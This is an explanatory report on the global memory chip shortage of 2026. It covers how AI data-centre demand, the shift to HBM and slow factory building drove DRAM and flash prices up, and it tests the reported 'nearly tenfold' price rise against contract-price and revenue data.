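# The corporate scramble for memory chips and the rise in holiday electronics prices, November 2026

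## Memory chips, their makers and the events of November 2026

In 2026 makers of computers, phones, cars and game consoles could not buy as many memory chips as they wanted. Memory chips hold a machine's data, and nearly every electronic device contains some. On 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, The Wall Street Journal's *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* (2026) traced the shortage to the rapid building of data centres for artificial intelligence and called it a once-in-a-generation crunch. The Journal reported that memory prices had risen nearly tenfold in a year and that MacBooks, Xbox consoles and Echo Dots cost more as the holiday season began. Other outlets passed on the details. The eToday reporter 이 (2026) wrote in *머스크도 ‘을’ 신세⋯삼전닉스 공장에 상주하는 글로벌사 직원들* that companies had set up purchasing war rooms and were searching eBay for chips, and The Korea Daily's *Memory Semiconductor Shortage*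 (2026) added that some technology firms had housed staff next to Samsung's plants in South Korea.

### What the chips do

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's fast working memory. It holds whatever the processor is using, such as an open document or the state of a game. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting its contents, and it loses them when the power goes off.

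NAND flash is the memory that stores files, apps and photographs. It traps charge behind an insulating layer, where the charge stays for years without power. Flash is much slower to read than DRAM but costs far less per gigabyte, so a device usually has many times more flash than DRAM.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of eight to sixteen DRAM chips, joined by thousands of vertical connections and mounted right beside an AI processor. These processors calculate faster than ordinary memory modules can supply data, and HBM's short, very wide connection to the processor narrows the gap. The main customer is Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors. ARY News' *AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis*, a Reuters report, describes how makers gave more of their production to HBM after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The industry calls all other DRAM conventional, including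 the DDR4 and DDR5 in PCs and ordinary servers and the low-power type, LPDDR, in phones and thin laptops.

An ordinary laptop might have 16 gigabytes of DRAM, 512 gigabytes of flash and no HBM. Nvidia's Vera Rubin, an AI server the size of a wardrobe, has 36 CPU sockets (each the mount for one general-purpose processor). 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the market research firm Counterpoint, puts the server's DRAM at 1.5 terabytes per socket, nearly triple the amount in the previous generation. Each socket therefore has as much conventional DRAM as about 94 such laptops, and the full rack has 54 terabytes, enough for some 3,400 laptops.

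Each rack also has a little over 20 terabytes of HBM, as Nvidia specifies 72 AI processors per rack with 288 gigabytes each. The University of Southern California's *DRAM Deficit* likens the memory of one new AI chip to that of several powerful PCs; each of these processors has 18 times the memory of the 16-gigabyte laptop. The amount of flash in the server depends on the drives its owner fits. Most of the DRAM in an AI server is conventional, the same kind that laptop makers buy, so the conventional DRAM figure matters more to laptop buyers than the HBM figure.

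### Who makes them

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM: Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, both South Korean, and Micron Technology, based in Boise, Idaho. All three have favoured HBM, according to *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and SK hynix, as Nvidia's main supplier, has gone furthest. A fourth company, China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), sells mostly conventional DRAM.

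TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, estimated industry-wide DRAM revenue at $192.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Samsung earned $72.8 billion (37.8 percent), SK hynix $55.3 billion (28.7 percent) and Micron $39.75 billion (20.6 percent), according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint Research's estimates are within half a percentage point of these shares and include CXMT. The table below combines earlier quarters from Counterpoint's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* with its latest quarterly figures, published by the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

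| Share of DRAM revenue | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| SK hynix | 39% | 33% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | 22% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | 4% | 5% | 10% | 9% |

These are shares of revenue, so a company can lose share while shipping as many chips as before. SK hynix fell from first place to a distant second in a year, and its heavy reliance on HBM is a likely reason. 凤凰网 reports that HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but HBM's share of total DRAM revenue shrank because DDR revenue rose 500 percent and LPDDR revenue almost 400 percent. The makers with more conventional DRAM to sell gained most from this growth. SK hynix regained four percentage points of share in the third quarter, when it raised prices sharply for its cloud customers.

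CXMT's rise has taken a little market share from the big three. Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims wrote in January 2026 that three companies made more than 90 percent of memory chips (*The Global Memory-Chip Shortage Will Cost Us All*). By Counterpoint's figures, their share of DRAM revenue fell from 92 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 88 percent a year later. Counterpoint thinks CXMT may now lose some share as its rivals ship HBM4, the newest and most expensive generation of HBM. A few smaller Taiwanese firms, such as Nanya and Winbond, sell older types of DRAM that the leaders are abandoning.

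Flash has more makers, among them Japan's Kioxia, America's Sandisk and China's YMTC, but Samsung leads there too. Flash revenue also reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, put it at around 400 percent above the year before. Bits shipped rose only 14 percent, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices.

### Contract prices and spot prices

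Memory chips are sold at contract prices and spot prices. The contract price is what a large buyer, such as a PC maker or a cloud company, negotiates with a chip maker for the next month's or quarter's deliveries. Most DRAM is sold at contract prices. The spot price is what a buyer pays for chips available immediately, mostly from traders, and it changes daily. Smaller companies that have no contract with Samsung or Micron pay the spot price.

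The spot market handles only a small part of the chip volume, but purchasing managers watch it because the spot price tends to move before the contract price and gives them some idea of what the next round of contract talks will bring. It is a rough guide, since a few traders who hoard or dump chips can shift the spot price a good deal while the large PC makers go on paying the prices they agreed.

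TrendForce and similar firms survey buyers and sellers and publish average contract prices, usually as a percentage change on the previous quarter. Those changes compound. Mims gave a rise of 50 percent for the last quarter of 2025 and a forecast of another 40 to 50 percent by the end of March 2026. On those figures, memory that cost $100 in September 2025 cost $150 at the end of the year and would cost between $210 and $225 by the end of March. TrendForce's forecast for the last quarter of 2026 is smaller, at 10 to 15 percent for conventional DRAM contract prices, but that increase would come on top of the earlier ones.

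Some large buyers now also sign agreements that run for several years. In its *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, the semiconductor research firm TechInsights expects these to make buyers less dependent on the spot market and perhaps to dampen DRAM's notorious swings.

### Why the industry swings between glut and shortage

The swings come largely from how long factories take to build. A memory executive told Reuters in late 2025 that new capacity takes at least two years (The Financial Express' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis*). A plant ordered during a shortage may therefore not produce chips until the shortage is over. High prices also tempt competitors to build at the same time, so the new capacity tends to arrive all at once.

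Once a plant is running, its owner has little reason to slow it down. Most of the cost of a memory chip is the building and the machines, which the owner pays for whether or not they run. Silicon, chemicals and electricity are a smaller part, so it makes sense to keep producing even at prices too low to have justified building the plant. Common technical standards also make one company's DDR5 much like another's, so buyers with a choice take the cheapest, and in a glut every maker's price falls.

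Demand is no more flexible in the short run. A laptop will not start without DRAM, and its maker cannot redesign it in a month to use half as much. Fairly modest changes in demand can therefore move prices a great deal in either direction, as some invented numbers show. Suppose output is fixed and a 10 percent price rise cuts orders by only about 2 percent (a price elasticity of −0.2). If buyers want 20 percent more chips at the old price, the price has to rise by a factor of 1.2 to the fifth power, to about two and a half times its old level, before orders match output again. If demand instead falls by 20 percent, the factor is 0.8 to the fifth power and the price drops by two thirds.

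A maker can do little about this alone. Jim Handy, a veteran memory analyst, told Lee (2026), in *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing*, that a supplier charging less than its competitors would quickly sell all its stock to the first buyers. The argument is sound unless the maker also rations its chips.

A bust also helps cause the next shortage. Memory makers lost heavily in the slump of 2022 and 2023, and Supply Chain Connect's *The AI Boom is Driving a Memory Chip Shortage* links the recent downturns to under-investment and late expansion. The executive who spoke to Reuters said makers were still wary of overbuilding at the end of 2025, though prices were already climbing, because they feared the new plants would stand idle once the surge passed.

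Analysts differ on whether the present boom will end like the earlier ones. TechInsights expects the industry's profit margins to settle above their past averages, while Handy warns that a slowdown in AI spending could weaken the market. Sales figures partly support his caution. According to Counterpoint data reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent. Because the growth came mostly from higher prices, revenue would fall about as fast as prices did, except where long-term agreements hold prices up.

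### From the first price rises to the November report

Contract prices were rising well before most shoppers had reason to notice. Samsung sharply raised its server memory prices about seven months before the announcements by Apple and Microsoft.

- July to September 2025: Higher contract prices for conventional DRAM, along with larger shipments, lift the industry's revenue by 30.9 percent in one quarter, to $41.4 billion.
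- November 2025: Samsung raises its prices for server memory by up to 60 percent, according to the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025).
- 26 November 2025: TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) warns that the makers' stocks are almost gone and that contract prices will rise for old and new types of chip alike.
- October to December 2025: Another sharp rise in contract prices takes quarterly DRAM revenue to $53.58 billion, as Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) later records.
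- 25 June 2026: Apple and Microsoft announce higher device prices.
- 22 August 2026: Chen (2026), in *Amazon devices are the latest casualties of the memory shortage price hikes*, reports increases across Amazon's range, from the Echo to the Kindle.
- October 2026: SK hynix presents its third-quarter results, and CXMT publishes its own on 30 October.
- 25 November 2026: The Wall Street Journal publishes its account of the shortage.

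## Why AI data centres left other buyers short of memory, and when supply may grow

The shortage began with spending by a few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their combined capital spending will almost double in 2026 and grow by another 50 percent in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026). DRAM and flash account for 47 percent of the total in 2026 and a forecast 68 percent in 2027, so a good part of the growth comes from higher memory prices. For every $100 the cloud companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including about $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including about $202 on memory. Spending on everything else, from processors to buildings, would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027.

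### From data centre orders to fewer chips for laptops

Training AI models takes a great deal of HBM. When the cloud companies began running models for large numbers of users, they also built more ordinary servers. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) describes how their orders expanded from HBM, low-power DRAM and the largest server modules to server modules of every size. These modules, called RDIMMs, are the standard plug-in memory for servers and use much the same DDR5 chips as a desktop PC.

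AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, added to demand for memory. Much of their work, such as scheduling and preparing data, runs on a server's general-purpose processors (CPUs), and each CPU needs its own conventional DRAM. AI servers traditionally had one CPU for every eight AI processors. TrendForce (2026) sees the ratio moving towards one to four, and in Nvidia's NVL72 racks it is already one to two.

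Forecasters did not expect demand on this scale. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that server shipments would grow by about 4 percent in 2026. In July 2026, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027, Easing Supply Constraints* (2026) put growth at 17 percent.

Memory makers could not raise output much, so they shifted more of their production to HBM. HBM took about 18 percent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, and its share is expected to reach 22 percent at the end of 2026 and 30 percent a year later, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). Kim Taewoo, an executive vice president at Samsung, gave Reuters similar figures of about 20 percent now and nearly 30 percent in 2027, according to *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*.

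The makers also sent more of their conventional DRAM to servers. TrendForce estimates that HBM and RDIMMs, the ordinary server modules, together make up 51 percent of the DRAM bits supplied in 2026. HBM is only about 9 percent, which leaves 42 percent for RDIMMs. On the same figures, RDIMMs also take more wafers than HBM (roughly 36 in every 100, against 22), although HBM gets most of the blame for the shortage.

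Makers of PCs, phones and consoles share the remaining supply. TrendForce explains that cloud companies accepted higher prices to secure their memory, so other buyers had to match those prices or lose their allocation. North American cloud companies ordered extra RDIMMs in the third quarter of 2026 even after settling multi-year contracts, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Some of this buying may be stockpiling. TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) warns that customers who buy early to protect themselves are widening the deficit.

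### Why a gigabyte of HBM takes more silicon

A maker can use a wafer for HBM or DDR5, but gets far fewer gigabytes from HBM. The vertical connections through each chip in the stack and the circuits for the wide link to the processor take up area that could have stored data. TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) put HBM's area at 60 percent more than that of other DRAM, and its yield, the share of output that works, at only 50 to 60 percent.

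Stacking helps explain the low yield, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 98 percent chance of surviving (an invented figure), about 78 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work, but only 72 percent of sixteen-layer stacks.

HBM's larger area and lower yield both increase the amount of wafer it needs, and the two effects multiply. For example, if 90 percent of conventional chips work and 55 percent of HBM does, a gigabyte of HBM needs 1.6 × 0.90 ÷ 0.55, or about 2.6 times as much wafer as a gigabyte of conventional DRAM.

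The ratio has since grown. Micron's Manish Bhatia said in June 2026 that it was more than three to one and increasing with each generation (S&P Global, 2026). Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, puts it at three or four to one. TrendForce's shares for the end of 2026 imply a slightly lower ratio of about 2.9 to one, since HBM uses 22 percent of wafers and yields 9 percent of bits, while the other 78 percent of wafers yield 91 percent.

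Suppose a memory maker produces 100 wafers of conventional DRAM, each holding 2,000 gigabytes, for a total of 200,000. If it moves 20 of those wafers to HBM, other buyers lose 40,000 gigabytes, enough for 2,500 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Because a wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of HBM, the 20 wafers produce 13,333 gigabytes, enough for 46 of Nvidia's newest AI processors. Total output falls by 13 percent, even though the factory still processes 100 wafers.

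By the same calculation, the roughly 21 terabytes of HBM in a Vera Rubin rack take up wafers that could have made about 62 terabytes of conventional DRAM. The HBM therefore reduces the supply available to laptop makers slightly more than the rack's 54 terabytes of conventional DRAM do. In total, the rack's memory uses as much silicon as the memory in about 7,300 laptops.

The industry's actual shift to HBM in 2026 is much smaller than 20 wafers in 100. HBM's share of wafers rises by four percentage points, which takes away about 5 percent of the wafers that would otherwise make conventional DRAM. That is too little to explain the shortage, and the rush for server modules probably contributed more. The shift in 2027 will be larger. If HBM's share goes from 22 to 30 percent, total wafer output has to grow by 11 percent to keep the number of conventional DRAM wafers unchanged.

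### DDR5 became more profitable than HBM

The usual explanation for the shift to HBM is that it pays better, and until 2025 it did. In the second quarter of that year, HBM3e, then the leading generation, cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5. HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit, so it earns more per wafer than DDR5 when its price per bit is more than three times as high, ignoring the cost of stacking.

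TrendForce predicted in October 2025 that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3e from the first quarter of 2026, and that makers might then give DDR5 more capacity. Some had started doing so by December, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025).

As predicted, 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce estimates based on chip size, yield and price. Makers and their customers set HBM prices once a year. Nvidia had opened the talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, so HBM missed much of the later price rise. By July 2026, Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly using their flexible capacity for server DDR5 and other conventional memory, while still making the HBM they had promised (Wang,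 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*).

This weakens the motive to move more wafers to HBM, but it helps laptop buyers only a little, because much of the extra DDR5 goes into servers. It still helps them because a wafer moved back from HBM to DDR5 yields about three times as many gigabytes, and cloud companies that get enough server memory have less reason to bid for the rest.

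TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 122 percent in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, with HBM4 costing up to $5.50, Sean reports. Even so, DDR5 may still bring in more revenue per wafer. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) cites a contract price of $48 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in September 2026, or $3 per gigabit. Since a DDR5 wafer holds about three times as many gigabits, HBM would have to cost about $9 per gigabit to match its revenue. The $48 price comes from an earnings call at Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, and the largest cloud customers may well pay less. Their discount would have to be very large for HBM to earn as much per wafer as DDR5.

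Samsung and TrendForce nevertheless expect HBM's share of wafers to keep rising, so current revenue per wafer cannot be the makers' only concern. They have HBM contracts to fulfil. They also benefit from continued AI build-out, because AI processors cannot run without HBM and every new AI server brings orders for conventional DRAM too.

### What the 70 percent figure counts

Many articles on the shortage say that data centres will use 70 percent of the memory made in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Ate the Memory Market*, makes the narrower claim that they will use more than 70 percent of the high-end memory chips. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers will consume 70 percent of memory chips made in 2026* gives the figure as up to 70 percent of all memory produced worldwide, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, apparently Mims's January column. Neither Faisal nor Tom's Hardware says who calculated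 the figure, whether it includes flash or which chips count as high-end.

The claim is plausible for high-end chips, if these are HBM and the newer kinds of DDR5, but it looks too high for memory as a whole. TrendForce's 51 percent covers only HBM and RDIMMs. Data centres' full share is higher, because some AI servers also use low-power DRAM. HBM and RDIMMs take about 58 percent of DRAM production when measured in wafers. TrendForce estimates that servers take a smaller share of flash, a little over 40 percent of bits.

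TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) relays a much smaller estimate from Taiwan's Commercial Times, that AI will take nearly 20 percent of DRAM supply. The estimate counts fast memory, such as HBM and the GDDR7 made for graphics processors, by the wafers needed to produce it. It covers only AI's own use of memory, so it does not measure all the memory that data centres buy.

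### Why output cannot rise quickly

The main obstacle to increasing supply is clean-room space, the dust-free halls where chip-making machines stand. Asked in December 2025 why it was not adding space faster, Micron said that clean rooms take time to build and that most of the growth in 2026 would come from newer production processes (summarised in Statementdog's *美光科技 (MU) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*). A newer process makes the memory cells smaller, so each wafer holds more bits, but the gain per wafer is limited and the maker loses some output while it changes the machines.

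After a plant's building is finished, the owner still has to wait for machines, install them and raise the share of chips that work, and each wafer takes months to process. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) therefore forecasts little output from the plants due in 2027 until the second half of that year, and no large contribution before 2028.

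Part of the delay in new supply is deliberate and keeps prices high for longer. Micron's managers said they would keep capital spending disciplined and match supply growth to demand.

Counterpoint reportedly expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by only 50 percent from 2026 to 2028, or about 22 percent a year. If Counterpoint is measuring capacity in wafers and HBM takes 30 percent of them in 2028, the number of wafers available for conventional DRAM will grow by about 35 percent over the two years.

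The table gives dates for the main projects in South Korea and the United States. The dates come from TrendForce (2025), MarketBeat (2025), Wang's *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* (2026), and *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* from the hardware blog Borecraft.

| Project | Expected production | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P4, second phase (South Korea) | By the second quarter of 2026, at 60,000 wafers a month | TrendForce |
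| SK hynix, M15X (South Korea) | Earlier than first planned, starting at 10,000 wafers a month | Borecraft |
| Micron, first new Idaho plant (United States) | First wafers in mid-2027 | MarketBeat |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 (South Korea) | Late 2027, or 2028 | TrendForce; Borecraft |
| Samsung, Onyang HBM expansion (South Korea) | 2029 | Wang |

The two dates for P5 differ because the sources were written at different times. Samsung planned P5 for late 2027 as of October 2025, and Borecraft gave 2028 in May 2026.

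HBM could absorb much of this new capacity. Samsung's HBM production may rise from about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 250,000 in 2027, according to industry estimates that 卜 cites. That increase of 70,000 wafers a month is more than the capacity of P4's entire second phase. TrendForce (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments across the industry will grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 and still fall short of demand.

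### When the shortage might end

Most people forecasting when the shortage will end have a stake in the answer. Companies that sell memory predict the longest shortages. ADATA, another Taiwanese module maker, has warned that the DRAM crisis could last ten more years, according to TechSpot's *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027* (2026). The research firms expect price rises to slow much sooner, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

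| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Woo-hyun, finance chief of SK hynix (이) | Supply constraints last until 2030 | Sells DRAM; customers who fear a long shortage sign longer contracts |
| Gerry Chen, chief executive of Team Group (Herbst) | Worst until mid-2027; no balance before the second half of 2028 | Rising prices have brought record revenue, though the firm also has to buy chips |
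| The Wall Street Journal (이) | At least until 2028, when new plants open | Sells no memory, but depends on industry sources |
| TrendForce (TrendForce; EconoTimes) | DRAM deficit widens in 2027; quarterly price rises slow to 0–5% in the second half | Sells research to the industry |
| Counterpoint (EconoTimes) | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Sells research to the industry |
| Willy Shih, Harvard Business School (Herbst) | New plants reach volume in late 2027 or 2028 | No evident stake |

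Chen has an incentive to emphasise the shortage, since Team Group's gross margin reached 49.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and customers who expect higher prices buy sooner. His date is still credible because it fits what TrendForce and Shih say about the new plants. SK hynix's date of 2030 is harder to check because it depends on AI demand outgrowing the output of both the plants now under construction and any that makers decide to build in the next year or two.

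The research firms' forecasts offer shoppers little relief, because prices that stabilise in mid-2027 would still be high. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for conventional DRAM add up to a further rise of between 8 and 31 percent over 2027. TrendForce has underestimated price rises before. In October 2025 it predicted that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise by 18 to 23 percent that quarter, but they rose by 45 to 50 percent.

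Shih points out that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived. In *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, Castellano (2026) similarly warns investors that the danger may come when the new factories start up.

### What could bring relief sooner

A cut in AI spending would ease the shortage fastest. TrendForce puts the DRAM deficit for 2026 at only 1 to 2 percent. That seems small beside the price rises, but it probably excludes buyers already driven away by high prices (smartphone production will fall by 15 to 20 percent in 2026). Data centres take at least 51 percent of DRAM bits, so if they ordered 10 percent less, that would free about 5 percent of world supply, and everyone else could have about 10 percent more. The effect might be larger if cloud companies have stockpiled, because they could use up their stocks before ordering again.

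There are some reasons to expect cloud companies to cut back on memory. A few already spend more cash than they bring in, and TrendForce calls cloud companies' response to expensive memory a key variable for 2027. Few cloud companies will want to spend over two thirds of their budgets on memory. They could put less memory in each server or use it more efficiently. Nvidia and Google have developed ways to compress the KV cache, the record of earlier text that a language model keeps in memory while it generates an answer. The saving may not last, since a company that needs less memory per user can serve more users with the same chips.

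CXMT could help other buyers more directly because it makes mostly conventional DRAM. If its share of the world's bits is close to its 9 percent share of revenue, a 20 percent increase in its output would add nearly 2 percent to world supply, about as much as the whole deficit TrendForce estimates for 2026. But restrictions on buying equipment are holding back Chinese makers' investment, according to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast*. CXMT is therefore more likely to ease the shortage than to end it.

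Flash should become easier to buy before DRAM does. TrendForce estimates that flash supply will fall 4 to 5 percent short of demand in 2026 and exceed it in the second half of 2027, as Chinese makers expand and demand for phones and laptops stays weak. The timing is uncertain, because a few months earlier TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* had called a meaningful expansion of capacity unlikely before late 2027 or 2028. AI agents could also create enough demand for fast storage drives to use up the surplus.

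Cheaper flash would lower the cost of storage in laptops and phones, but it cannot replace the DRAM they also need. It might eventually free some factory space for DRAM, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make both kinds of memory. They already put DRAM first when they expand, and a flash surplus would give them another reason to do so. They would still have to install different machines, so the change would help supply in 2028 rather than 2027.

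## How much memory prices rose, and what "nearly tenfold" measures

The Wall Street Journal reported that memory prices rose nearly tenfold in a year, but it is unclear which chip, price series and dates that figure is based on. Faisal, drawing on the Journal, wrote that the prices of some memory chips had risen tenfold, but did not name the chips. That is a narrower claim, since the price of a single product can rise much faster than the average. A tenfold rise is an increase of 900 percent, well above the percentages most market researchers have published. Compounding their quarterly changes gives a fair idea of how much the average price rose.

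### Contract prices quarter by quarter

TrendForce's estimates for conventional DRAM are the most useful series for measuring the rise because they track contract prices. TrendForce gives each quarter's change as a range and often revises it. It first forecast an increase of 8–13 percent for the last quarter of 2025, then raised that forecast twice. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports a similar revision for the first quarter of 2026, from 55–60 percent to 90–95 percent.

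Forecast errors of this size compound from quarter to quarter. A laptop maker that paid $100 for memory in the third quarter of 2025 and budgeted on the midpoints of TrendForce's first forecasts would have expected to pay $174 two quarters later. On the revised figures, the same memory would have cost $284.

Price rises then slowed. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast an increase of 13 to 18 percent for the third quarter, partly because PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. Some of the increase had also come early, because several memory makers had built expected rises into their second-quarter prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).

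Industry revenue gives a rough estimate of the second-quarter price rise. DRAM makers earned $53.58 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and about $155 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (calculated from the third quarter's $192.6 billion, which was 24.5 percent higher). If shipments stayed level, the average price rose by the same factor as revenue, about 2.9 times over the two quarters. Since prices rose 92.5 percent in the first quarter, they would have risen about 50 percent in the second.

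Conventional DRAM prices probably rose by more than the average, which was held down because makers had already agreed most of their HBM prices for the year. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, DRAM revenue rose by 29.4 percent while conventional contract prices rose by 45 to 50 percent.

The table's last column uses the midpoint of each range and, for the second quarter, the 50 percent estimate. A dash marks a missing figure.

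| Quarter | TrendForce forecast | Outcome | Price of memory that cost $100 in Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, raised to 18–23%, then 45–50% | 45–50% | $148 |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, raised to 90–95% | — | $284 |
| Q2 2026 | — | About 50% or more, estimated from revenue | $426 |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | — | $492 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | Quarter not over | $553 |

The third-quarter forecast may also have been too low. Revenue rose by 24.5 percent that quarter, although larger shipments could explain part of the difference. TrendForce had warned on 9 July that makers might keep raising their quoted prices during the quarter because server memory was still in short supply.

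### Testing the tenfold figure

A price that rises tenfold in four quarters goes up by an average of 78 percent a quarter (1.78⁴ ≈ 10). In the table, only the first quarter of 2026 reached that rate.

The slower price growth in the second half of the year makes a tenfold rise even harder to reach. At the midpoints of the forecasts, prices rise by a factor of 1.3 over the third and fourth quarters combined, so they would have had to rise by a factor of 7.7 over the first two, or about 177 percent in each. TrendForce's highest figure for the first quarter was 95 percent, so the second quarter would have needed a rise of around 300 percent. If prices had quadrupled in one quarter, the makers would have earned roughly twice the revenue they did.

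The average contract price of conventional DRAM did not come close to rising tenfold in a year. Using the estimate of a 50 percent rise in the second quarter of 2026, the price rose about 3.8-fold in the four quarters to the end of 2026, and about 5.5-fold over five quarters, counting from the third quarter of 2025. If the second-quarter rise was 75 percent, these figures become 4.4-fold and 6.5-fold. Even over five quarters, a tenfold increase would require a second-quarter rise of 171 percent.

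Contract prices in the third quarter of 2025 were 171.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to a TrendForce figure cited in *Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold* (Ngo, 2026). If that figure covers the same mix of chips as the table, contract prices passed ten times their summer 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026, a little under two years later.

### Which chips might have risen tenfold

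The price rise for an individual chip could still match the Journal's figure. The price of the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, an older type used in PCs, is widely quoted. Rojas cites figures from DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, showing that it averaged $27.50 in October 2026, up from $26 in September. That was its nineteenth monthly rise in a row. Rojas does not say whether this is a contract or spot price, but the long run of increases suggests a contract price, since spot prices seldom go that long without a dip.

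If the DDR4 chip's price had risen tenfold in a year, the chip would have cost $2.75 in October 2025. Rojas says the price was more than double its level of the previous autumn, which suggests a rise much smaller than tenfold.

DDR5 is a better candidate for the "nearly tenfold" rise. Team Group's contract price for a 16-gigabit chip was $48 in September 2026, so a tenfold rise would require a price of about $4.80 a year earlier. According to TrendForce, HBM3e cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. If HBM3e then cost about $1.67 per gigabit, TrendForce's average for HBM in 2026, DDR5 cost less than 42 cents per gigabit, or under $6.70 for a 16-gigabit chip. By this rough estimate, the chip's price would have risen at least sevenfold in around 15 months.

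This is only an estimate, since HBM prices may have changed between 2025 and 2026. It shows how one buyer could see a nearly tenfold rise while the average price rose about half as much. TrendForce expected the increases in server DRAM prices starting in July 2026 to apply mainly to customers without long-term agreements and to extra chips sold outside those agreements.

If, for example, half of all server memory sells under agreements that limit the increase to 5 percent, and the average price rises 15.5 percent, everyone else pays 26 percent more on average. A buyer without an agreement can therefore face much larger increases than TrendForce's average, quarter after quarter.

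### Why other measures give different answers

Revenue per bit is a useful check on the contract survey because it depends on what customers paid. Counterpoint's figures show that DRAM revenue rose 4.69-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by about 4 percent. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold. HBM held this average down. DDR revenue rose sixfold, so if DDR shipments also grew by 4 percent, the average DDR price rose about 5.8-fold.

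Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Demand destruction is now measurable*, reports that memory costs rose about 350 percent over the year, to about 4.5 times their starting level. The figure is weak evidence by itself because the AI model Claude wrote the underlying research report, but it agrees with the calculation from Counterpoint's data.

Flash memory's average price rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level over the same year, based on dividing revenue growth by shipment growth, so flash does not account for the tenfold figure either.

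Much of the difference between measures comes from their starting dates. 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), a Korean report based on Japan's Nikkei newspaper, reports that DRAM prices have more than doubled since the end of 2025. Prices had already risen sharply before then. Using the midpoints in the table above, the price at the end of 2026 is 5.5 times that of the third quarter of 2025, 3.8 times that of the fourth quarter, and about twice that of the first quarter of 2026.

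According to the same report, prices set records for ten months in a row, while Rojas counts 19 months of increases. Both counts can be right, even for the same chip, because a price that starts below its old peak can rise for months before setting a record.

In September 2026 the older 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $3.25 per gigabit, more than the newer, faster DDR5 chip at $3. TrendForce found that Taiwanese firms' extra DDR4 production could not fully replace what the large makers had stopped making. A price series based on DDR4 therefore partly reflects this lost supply, as well as demand from AI.

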